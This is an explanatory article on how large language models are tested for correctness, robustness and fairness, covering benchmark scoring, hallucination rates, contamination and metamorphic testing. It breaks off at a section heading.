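# Testing large language models for correctness, robustness, fairness and trustworthiness

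## How machine-learning models are tested and what language models change

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents, write code and hold a conversation. Researchers and companies test these models for four properties. Correctness is how often a model gets things right. Robustness is how well it stays correct when the input or its setting is disturbed. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how the model treats people or groups. Trustworthiness is a looser term that covers these three and other properties, such as safety and privacy. Many of the testing methods come from software engineering, where researchers were publishing on tests for machine-learning systems as early as 2007.

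An ordinary program test has three parts: an input, an expected output, and a check that compares the program's output with the expected one to determine whether the program passes. Software engineers call this check a test oracle. To test a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, a tester might supply the input 100 and write down the expected output, 212. The oracle then only has to check that two numbers are equal, because the tester knew the answer before running the program.

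Testers often do not know the correct output, as with software that predicts next year's sales. The difficulty of deciding whether an output is right without an expected output is called the oracle problem. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), treats machine learning as an especially bad case of it. The survey repeats a remark by the computer scientists Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write a program whose output cannot be checked if the right answer were already known. Companies usually pay labelling firms to mark each example by hand, which is slow and expensive and often takes specialist knowledge. Unreliable oracles also produce false alarms, which are reported failures that are not faults in the model. The survey describes these as rare in traditional testing and common in machine-learning testing.

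### The 2019 definitions

A machine-learning model learns its decision rule from examples, while a programmer writes the rule for an ordinary program. Zhang and colleagues define machine-learning testing as any activity designed to reveal differences between a system's actual and required behaviour. This includes looking for mislabelled training examples as well as coding mistakes. They divide the subject into how to test, where to test and what to test.

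Before releasing a model, testers work out the requirements, collect or generate inputs, choose an oracle, run the tests, and repeat them after each repair to check that nothing else broke. After release, they monitor the running system, or split its users into two groups and give each group a different version. Testing after release matters because stored test data seldom fully represent future data.

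A fault may lie in the data (biased labels, say, or examples unlike those the model will later process), in the learning program that trains the model, or in the software library underneath. The survey covers eight properties to test: correctness, robustness, security, privacy, efficiency, fairness, interpretability, and whether the learning algorithm is more complex than the data warrant. Research effort was already uneven in 2019. Of the 144 papers, 93 centred on correctness and robustness, and around 120 dealt with models that learn from labelled examples.

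For correctness the survey gives a formula. Let x be an input from the stream of future inputs D, let h(x) be the label that the model assigns to it, and let c(x) be the true label. Then

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

In words, correctness is the probability that the model's label and the true label are the same. Nobody can compute this directly, because the future inputs have not arrived. Testers therefore set aside m examples with known labels and use the share that the model gets right as an estimate:

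Ê(h) = (number of test examples with h(x) = c(x)) / m.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the m examples resemble D. The estimate also has sampling error. With 1,000 randomly drawn examples and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

Robustness builds on correctness. If S is the system and δ(S) is the same system after someone has disturbed its data, its learning program or its software library, then

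r = E(S) − E(δ(S)).

So r is the drop in correctness that the disturbance causes, and a small r is good. But r needs to be read together with E, because a model that gives every input the same label has an r of zero under any disturbance of the wording, even though it is useless.

A stricter version concerns single inputs. A model is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every input x′ within a set distance of x. Distance is easy to define for images, which computers store as lists of numbers. It can be the number of pixels that differ, the largest change to any pixel, or the straight-line distance between the two lists.

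For fairness Zhang and colleagues offer no single formula, because the literature had proposed many and agreed on none. Fairness also tends to depend on the domain, with credit, housing and employment each having its own rules. Among the candidates:

- Fairness through unawareness requires only that the model does not explicitly use a protected attribute such as sex or race. Other facts, such as a person's neighbourhood, can carry the same information.
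- Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group.
- Equalised odds requires the same rate of favourable decisions among people whose true label is the same.
- Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same if the person's protected attribute had been different, along with whatever that attribute would have changed.
- Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people, which presupposes a measure of similarity.

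Demographic parity and equalised odds can conflict. Suppose that two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and that 60 in one group and 30 in the other would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves 60 and 30, which satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity. If the lender requires 45 approvals in each group, the model must refuse 15 people who would repay and approve 15 who would not, which violates equalised odds. Testing cannot settle which definition is right, so a tester has to choose one first, and that choice is partly moral or legal.

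Trustworthiness has no formula. Zhang and colleagues use the word for the general concern that motivates testing, and connect it with correctness, robustness, privacy, efficiency and fairness. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one property beside correctness, robustness and fairness. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025), which classifies benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), has a "safety and trustworthiness" category that contains bias, toxicity, robustness, leaks of training data and personality-like traits. Because these schemes differ, for example on whether robustness is part of trustworthiness, two models that have both passed "trustworthiness tests" may have passed quite different tests.

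### A classifier and a chatbot

The definitions work as intended for a sentiment classifier, which labels a product review as positive, negative or neutral. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 reviews by hand and the classifier agrees with them on 900. Its estimated correctness is 0.90. The tester then adds typing errors to every review, and the classifier agrees with the labels on 840. Correctness falls to 0.84, so r is 0.06. To test fairness, the tester can take the reviews that people labelled positive and compare how often the classifier recognises those written by native speakers and those written by non-native speakers.

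Even here, text causes some trouble that images do not, because changing a single character can change the true label. For example, when "not good" becomes "now good", a classifier should change its label. The tester can see that the true label has changed and discard the case, so every formula still has a definite value.

The correctness formula doesn't work for a chatbot asked "should I see a doctor about this headache?" because there is no single true answer to use as c(x). One good reply might list the warning signs that call for urgent care, another might ask how long the pain has lasted, and a third might suggest rest and a visit to the doctor if the pain persists. Their wording differs, so a check for equality would fail at least two of them. A reply can also be partly right, with nine sound sentences and one dangerous one, but the formula counts each output as simply right or wrong.

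Language models have broadened what counts as correct. Hudson and colleagues note that correctness testing now includes checks for hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. They also give the example of a customer-service model that must be both polite and accurate. Under those requirements, an accurate but rude reply is incorrect.

The stream of future inputs D is also harder to define. Next month's product reviews will probably look much like last month's, but no one can say what people will type into a general chatbot, and a few words about a headache leave out most of what a doctor would want to know. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that standard language benchmarks rarely match the setting in which a company deploys a model. Labelling new examples for each setting does not scale either. Failures can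 be sparse and depend on phrasing, so testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a model. Developers also now build applications on ready-made models without collecting a training set, so they usually have no labelled test set.

The robustness formula has the same problems because it subtracts one correctness from another. Prompts also have no natural distance between them, which is a problem for local robustness. The number of changed characters is a misleading measure. Adding "after a fall" to the headache question changes only a few characters but should change the advice, whereas the advice should stay the same when the whole question is reworded, even though nearly every character changes. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes variations that change only the wording or format from variations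 that change the meaning.

They also point out that a prompt is both the input to the model and part of the program, because developers write prompt templates with gaps that the user's words fill. If a tester rewords the template, it is unclear whether the input or the system has changed, whereas the 2019 formulas treated the input, x, and the system, h, as separate.

Finally, the notation h(x) assumes that the same input always gives the same output, but language models usually choose each next word partly by chance, to a degree that developers control with a setting called temperature. Dobslaw and colleagues cite evidence that repeated queries can give inconsistent outputs even at temperature zero, where the choice should be deterministic. This problem is the easiest to fix, because the tester can take the probability over runs as well as over inputs. Correctness then becomes the chance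 that a random run on a random input gives an acceptable answer, though measuring it requires many more runs per question.

The fairness formulas fail for a different reason. Demographic parity and equalised odds compare how often a model decides in favour of people in different groups, and a paragraph of medical advice is not a decision. A tester can still apply the formulas by checking each reply for one thing, such as whether it recommends seeing a doctor, but the result covers only that recommendation. Differences in tone, or in how much weight the reply gives the pain, go unmeasured unless the tester records them too.

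Correctness can be tested in the same way, and this seems to be the usual approach. Instead of an open question about a headache, the model gets a described patient and four options, one of which is right. Cao, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCompass*, call scoring against such fixed answers objective evaluation, as opposed to subjective evaluation, in which no unique answer exists and typically another language model does the grading. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching against a stored answer contributed to the score in 81.3% of them and was the only measure in 40.7%. A language model acted as judge in 17.1%, and people rated answers in 13.0%. Yet 46.4% of the benchmarks contained at least some free-response questions. Most of the field has kept exact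 matching and shaped its questions to suit. This makes scores easy to compute and repeatable, but a model that can pick "see a doctor today" from four options might not give that advice unprompted, or give it clearly.

### What researchers test in practice

Hudson and colleagues adapted the 2019 scheme for language models, using two large literature reviews. They marked which of the older topics language-model research had taken up, and they added new entries. Some of these cover tests of the four properties across the many tasks one model can perform. Others cover tests for medical use, tests for social science, and personality tests, in which researchers give a model a questionnaire written for people. The entries for particular uses matter for the oracle problem because each points to a possible source of right answers. Doctors can judge medical advice, and survey data from people can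 serve as a standard for a model that imitates survey respondents.

Research on testing language models now concentrates largely on the finished model. Hudson and colleagues note that people who build on these models often cannot test the training data because they do not know what text it contains. The researchers also examined five popular open-source testing tools. All five offered some kind of oracle and tests of correctness, but none offered tests of data or of the underlying software library. Practitioners rarely used academic testing terms. Of 11,344 discussion threads from an online forum about running language models, about 0.8% contained any testing-related keyword, and none contained the phrase "test oracle".

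The best-known figure from Hudson and colleagues is that 74 of the 76 benchmarks in OpenCompass, a popular collection maintained by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested correctness. They counted one of the other two, CrowS-Pairs, as a fairness test because it measures social stereotypes. The other, AdvGLUE, tests robustness by applying deliberate textual attacks to standard language tasks. They acknowledge that the count covers a single collection focused on general capabilities, and they expected their March 2024 snapshot to become outdated quickly.

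The collection has since more than doubled. OpenCompass' *Dataset Statistics*, an undated but later list, has 185 entries, nine of them labelled "Safety". Those nine include AdvGLUE and the English and Chinese versions of CrowS-Pairs. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 283 benchmarks and places 37 of them under risk and reliability: 15 on safety (two of which measure stereotypes), 13 on hallucination, six on robustness and three on data leaks.

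| Count | Benchmarks | Robustness | Stereotypes or fairness | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson and colleagues, March 2024 | 76 | 1 | 1 | 2.6% |
| OpenCompass, later list | 185 | 1 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Ni and colleagues, 2025 | 283 | 6 | 2 | 2.8% |

The imbalance that Hudson and colleagues found does not seem to result from the date of their study or from what they collected. But the exact shares deserve little weight because they depend on who classifies the tests. Ni and colleagues put IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, under robustness, while OpenCompass labels it "Instruction Following". Hallucination benchmarks would count as correctness tests under the wider meaning of correctness.

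Counting benchmarks also ignores their size. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, pooled 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to see how well they cover the risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One bias benchmark, BBQ, supplied 58,492 of those questions, or 30%. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by risk, and reported that on average 31.2% of the relevant ones concerned unreliable performance, which the code's categories describe as inconsistent behaviour across similar inputs. But even a question on this topic can reveal inconsistency only if the tester asks it more than once or in more than one wording, so whether a benchmark tests robustness depends as much on how the tester uses it as on what it contains.

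### Four features that complicate testing

Terragni names four features of language models that make the oracle problem worse. Each has led testers to use designs that the 2019 formulas did not cover.

- The output is open-ended. A reply can be of any length and can mix true statements with false ones, so testers need written grading criteria and a person or a model to apply them.
- Several different answers to one prompt can be valid, and human labellers may not agree on which ones are. Testers who cannot write down the right answer can sometimes still say how the answers to two related prompts should compare, a rule known as a metamorphic relation.
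- The output is highly sensitive to context, and Dobslaw and colleagues cite findings that a subtle change of wording can reverse a model's response. A good score on exam questions is therefore weak evidence about conversations with worried patients, which is a reason to run trials with the people who will use the system.
- The output varies between runs, so one pass or failure is a single draw from a range of possible behaviour. Dobslaw and colleagues propose aggregated oracles, which base the verdict on many runs of the same test.

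## Questions with known answers

The oldest measure of a model's correctness is the share of its answers that match an answer key, a list of the correct answers to the test questions. Multiple-choice answers are easy to check, but multiple-choice questions are unlike most conversations with a chatbot, so testers also use factual questions that the model answers in its own words.

### Short answers and three outcomes

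SimpleQA, a well-known example, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed each question to have a single indisputable answer, which makes replies easy to grade even though their wording can vary. They also picked questions that were hard for GPT-4, a leading model at the time.

A program that looks for identical text would reject "15 August" if the key had "August 15", so a second language model usually does the grading. *Cortex*, a paper on moving information from a model's prompt into its parameters, includes a typical set of instructions for such a grader. As *Cortex* (2026) describes it, the grader receives the question, the stored answer and the reply, and returns one of three letters:

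- A (correct) if the reply gives the same information as the stored answer and adds nothing that contradicts it.
- B (incorrect) if the reply is wrong, incomplete or contradictory, or adds a false claim.
- C (not attempted) if the model refuses, admits that it does not know, or is too vague to make a factual claim.

The third outcome, abstention, is the main difference between these tests and an ordinary exam. Wei and colleagues wanted to find out whether models "know what they know". Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and skips those it isn't confident about.

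Suppose that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 24 wrongly, and abstains on the other 16. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, describe the two percentages that SimpleQA reports. One is the share of all questions that the model got right, here 60%. The other is the share of attempted questions that it got right, here 60 out of 84, or 71%. The single headline score F is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that leans towards the lower number. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions,

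F = 2C / (N + A),

which gives 120/184, or 65%.

F discourages guessing only weakly. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, where p is the model's probability of being right. The attempt therefore raises the score whenever p is above F/2. The model in the example would raise its score by answering any question on which it is more than 33% confident, even though it would get many of those wrong.

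### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests do not discourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' factual errors partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. They show that after this stage, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

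Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and the scoring method affects the result. Under plain accuracy, a correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets zero. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so abstaining is never the best choice.

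Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets ten right by chance, and scores 70, despite giving 30 false answers. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies against written criteria. It could give partial credit, but on its scale "I don't know" might still rank below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They conclude that adding specialised hallucination tests will not be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing, and they want those benchmarks to change their scoring.

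Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. If the model's confidence p is accurate, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold t.

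With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2, which does not match its formula. Answering with 80% confidence gives an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while answering with 70% confidence gives −0.2. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the tester should state the threshold in the prompt. Otherwise, whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more often may depend on a threshold that was not in the prompt. When the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold, and the tester can check whether it becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

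The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from benchmark scoring. Kalai and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and a survey of benchmarks, and report no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and hallucinations fell. They also acknowledge that three outcomes (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") are too few. Such scoring penalizes a date that is one day off as much as a dangerous error, and gives no credit for a useful clarifying question.

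### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers to questions in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched it with one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. This is the rule above with t = 0.5. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

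The penalty for wrong answers separated models with the same accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at high effort) both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Of the remaining questions, Grok 4 answered 64% incorrectly and GPT-5 81%, giving net scores of about 0 and −10. Only three leading models scored above zero at launch.

The firm calls those percentages of 64% and 81% the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it does not have the right answer. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 24 wrongly and abstains on 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%, though it answered only 24% of the questions wrongly.

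The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 private questions, which models answer without tools such as web search. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published numbers.

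| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | about 65–79% (second to Fable 5.2) | 59% | about 12–21% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

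Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the best net score, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. Whether it is the best model depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would all score in the low forties. With a penalty of 9, Argon would score about 30, Carbon about 16 and Fable 5.2 about −29. The models were not tested under these penalties and might have abstained more often if told of them, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the prompt.

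Scoring may encourage guessing, but developers seem to have a good deal of control over how much their models guess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%. The rates for OpenAI's models have also changed a lot within months. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on the older question set fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with a modest rise in accuracy. On the newer set, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor.

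A low rate can mean little by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on the leaderboard in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The hallucination rate can get worse when a model improves. If the model in the earlier example learned the answers to the 16 questions on which it abstained, it would have 76 correct answers and the same 24 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would rise from 60% to 100% because it would no longer abstain on any question. This could affect rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a general index that gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model's contribution from this test would then fall from 8.0 points to 7.6, although it had learned 16 more answers. The net score would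 rise from 36 to 52, and seems the better summary of the two.

Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. The grader in *Cortex* treats an incomplete answer as wrong, whereas AA-Omniscience puts partial answers in a separate category that does not count as hallucination. The rate also depends on which questions are used. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% on the older question set. On the new set, its accuracy was nearly the same, at 48%, but its hallucination rate was 4%.

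The effort level can also change the result. The leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort, compared with the 11% reported for high effort in October. Developers' announcements can obscure this difference. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra that each score was the highest at any effort level.

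### Test questions in the training data

Many benchmarks are on the internet, where developers collect much of their training text. A model may therefore have seen the questions and answers before the test, a problem researchers call contamination. Its score then partly reflects memorization and overstates how well it will do on new questions.

Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public questions with its scores on private ones of the same difficulty, since a model that has trained on the public questions should do better on them. AA-Omniscience allows this comparison. Its developer published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, removed them when it revised the test, and released a new public subset. Across 86 models, net scores on the new public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

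That result is weak evidence that the models are free of contamination in general. As Artificial Analysis (2026) explains, the firm adjusted the public subset so that models would score alike on both sets, and the comparison was made at launch, when models had had little chance to train on the new questions. The result is useful as a baseline for later models. If they do better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be a likely cause.

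The usual response to the criticism is to keep questions private or replace them regularly. About 60% of the firm's general index now comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding new problems from coding competitions. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) built MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark for which new questions can be generated, and tested six leading models on it.

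These measures have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a private answer key for mistakes, and testers still have to send their questions to the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers. Replacing questions makes scores from different dates harder to compare, as the change in Argon's rate shows. I would still trust a private or new test over an old public one for comparing recent models.

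### Altered medical exam questions

Another approach is to change a familiar question so that remembering its answer no longer helps. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions. They sampled 100 questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

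Six models then answered both versions of the 68 questions, with prompts that encouraged them to reason step by step. Bedi and colleagues argued that the clinical reasoning was the same in both versions, so a model that truly reasoned through the problem should do equally well. All six did worse:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
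| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The rows follow the paper's table. Its text lists the same six drops but matches three of them to different models, with 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. In both versions, the two models designed to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

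The study gives good evidence that a high exam score can depend on the form of the question, but weaker evidence that the models had memorised the answers or could not reason. To choose "none of the other answers", a model has to reject every other option, whereas in the original question it only has to find the best one. A model may also have learned that such options are rarely correct. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen.

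The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to models in use at the end of 2026. They also did not test models that could look up medical sources. They recommended limiting clinical use to supporting roles under human oversight until models could maintain their performance on unfamiliar cases. That seems reasonable for the models they tested, but a hospital choosing a model today would need new results.

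### Errors in the key

Another weakness of answer keys is that they record only one choice, so options that differ only in degree can be scored as right and wrong. Medical exams often ask for the best next step, and the second-best step may be acceptable when the best is unavailable. Bedi and colleagues discarded 32 questions for which the clinician did not confirm that "none of the other answers" was right once the keyed answer had been removed. The paper does not give the reasons, but one likely explanation is that another option was also defensible.

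Some answer keys are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes how a language-model agent wrote the test's original questions from academic and industry sources. The questions were meant to be precise and unambiguous, but the firm later revised some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores on the revised test were 2 points lower on average, with a median change of 0.6. In the same revision, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so the change in scores does not isolate the effect of the errors.

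Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the stored answers are wrong, they could explain at most 5% of the apparent mistakes made by a model that scores 40%, but more than half of those made by a model that scores 95%. Hallucination rates are especially sensitive to these errors because they leave out the questions that the model got right. A model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and nine abstentions has a rate of 57% (12 of 21). If three of the "wrong" answers were in fact right, its rate would fall to 50% (9 of 18).

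The grader can introduce similar errors. Kalai and colleagues warn that a language model used as a grader may sometimes accept a wrong answer that is stated confidently. Testers can reduce errors in both the key and the grading by having people review a sample of the grades, starting with questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key.

### What an answer key can measure

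With a reliable answer key and fresh questions, a tester can learn a good deal about what a model knows and whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge. Recognising those limits matters even to someone who will never ask the model trivia, because a model that makes up dates instead of admitting it doesn't know them may well make up other things. However, small differences between models should be interpreted with caution. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of about 57% was calculated from the roughly 630 questions it failed to answer correctly in a single run, so its two-point difference from GPT-6.2 Astra could easily be due to chance.

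These tests also leave out much of how people use models. AA-Omniscience bars web search, which many chatbots now have. Search can supply missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues point out that scoring by accuracy alone still rewards guessing when the search fails. Long answers can mix true and false statements, so grading them requires written criteria instead of an answer key. Exam scores are also poor predictors of how well people will do with a model's help, since people may misunderstand or ignore good advice.

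## Comparing answers to related prompts

Metamorphic testing checks a program without an answer key. The tester gives the program two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are consistent with each other. This is useful because someone has to write an answer key one question at a time, and many questions have no single answer. The computer scientist T. Y. Chen proposed the method for ordinary software in 1998, and researchers began publishing on its use with language software about 20 years later.

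The classic case is a program that calculates sines to 100 digits. A tester who enters x = 1.234 can't easily check the hundredth digit. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can also enter π − 1.234 and compare the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a fault without needing to know the correct sine of 1.234.

### How metamorphic testing works

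Testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication. If f is the program and x₁, …, xₙ are two or more inputs, then

I(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ O(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Whenever the inputs satisfy the input relation I, the outputs must satisfy the output relation O. For the sine program, I is x₂ = π − x₁ and O is f(x₂) = f(x₁). The output relation need not be equality. If someone searches a booking site for hotels in Sydney and then adds a price limit, every hotel in the second list should also be in the first.

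A relation is useful only if every correct program satisfies it, because otherwise a violation might not mean the program is faulty. A faulty program can still satisfy the relation. For example, a program that returned zero for every input would pass the sine test.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, describe four steps:

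1. The tester generates or selects a source input, such as a sentence from an existing collection.
2. The tester transforms it into a follow-up input, as the relation prescribes.
3. The program runs on both inputs.
4. The tester, or more often a script, checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation and reports a failure if they don't.

None of these steps requires human labels, so a tester can apply one relation to as much text as the budget for running the model allows.

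CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, was an influential early version for language software. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) describes its three types of test. A minimum functionality test fills in a template to make a simple case with an obvious answer, such as "I didn't love the flight" for a program that detects sentiment. An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the name of a place in a review. A directional test makes a change that should either move the output in a particular direction or leave it the same. For instance, adding a negative phrase to a negative review should not make its rating more positive. Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing. CheckList exposed weaknesses in commercial language software that accuracy scores can hide, including trouble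 with negation.

Cho and colleagues found a failure of this kind in GPT-4 on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and gives one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two are incompatible, and "neutral" otherwise. Their relation required the label to stay the same when the tester paraphrased the input. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase. Because the two versions meant the same thing, the tester could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing the correct label.

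The violation alone doesn't show which answer was wrong, so someone has to read the case. In the hypothesis, a man was performing, but nothing in the premise showed that he was, since he could have been playing at home. "Neutral" was therefore correct, and the paraphrase had caused GPT-4's error.

### A test of 36 relations

Cho and colleagues wanted to know how well the method works on language models in general. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 different relations. Most of these require the answer to stay the same, and the next largest group requires it to change. They then built LLMorph, a tool that implements 36 of the relations. An earlier framework, METAL, had 13, and its developers did not check how many of the violations it reported were real faults.

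The researchers ran LLMorph on a late-2023 version of GPT-4, on Llama 3.1 70B and on Hermes 2, a smaller open model. The models did four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. They carried out 561,267 test executions, each with a source input and its follow-ups.

On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. Rates varied far more between relations than between models, from 0% to 80%. Two relations about chains of inference almost never produced violations. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two entities and requires the model to name the opposite relationship, such as "child" instead of "parent". Cho and colleagues list it among the most useful because it produced many violations and few false alarms.

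To estimate how many of the violations were real faults, the researchers read up to three randomly chosen violations from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged about 60% to be real. (The paper gives the number inspected as 937 in its introduction and 967 in its results, where the share is 62%.) Out of 100 tests, about 18 would report a violation, and about 11 of those would be real faults and seven would be false alarms. This split is rough because the sample gave relations with few violations the same weight as those with many.

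The test inputs came from collections that already had labels, so the researchers could also check whether each source answer was right:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | about 53% of tests | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The paper's introduction describes the 11% as failures that traditional testing missed. The figure is a share of all tests, so it does not mean that metamorphic testing found 11% more faults. It also includes false alarms, and if only 60% of these violations were real, as in the inspected sample, it would be nearer 7%.

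Even that result slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the comparison used labels only for the source inputs. When a relation requires the answer to stay the same, the source's label is also correct for the follow-up, so a tester with labels could have marked both. For these relations, the gain over ordinary testing came from the extra inputs. The gain is much larger where no labels exist, since there would otherwise be no automatic check.

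All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well violate these relations less often. But the method's own sources of error do not depend much on the model under test. *LLMORPH*, the tool paper (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), reports the same runs.

### Where false alarms come from

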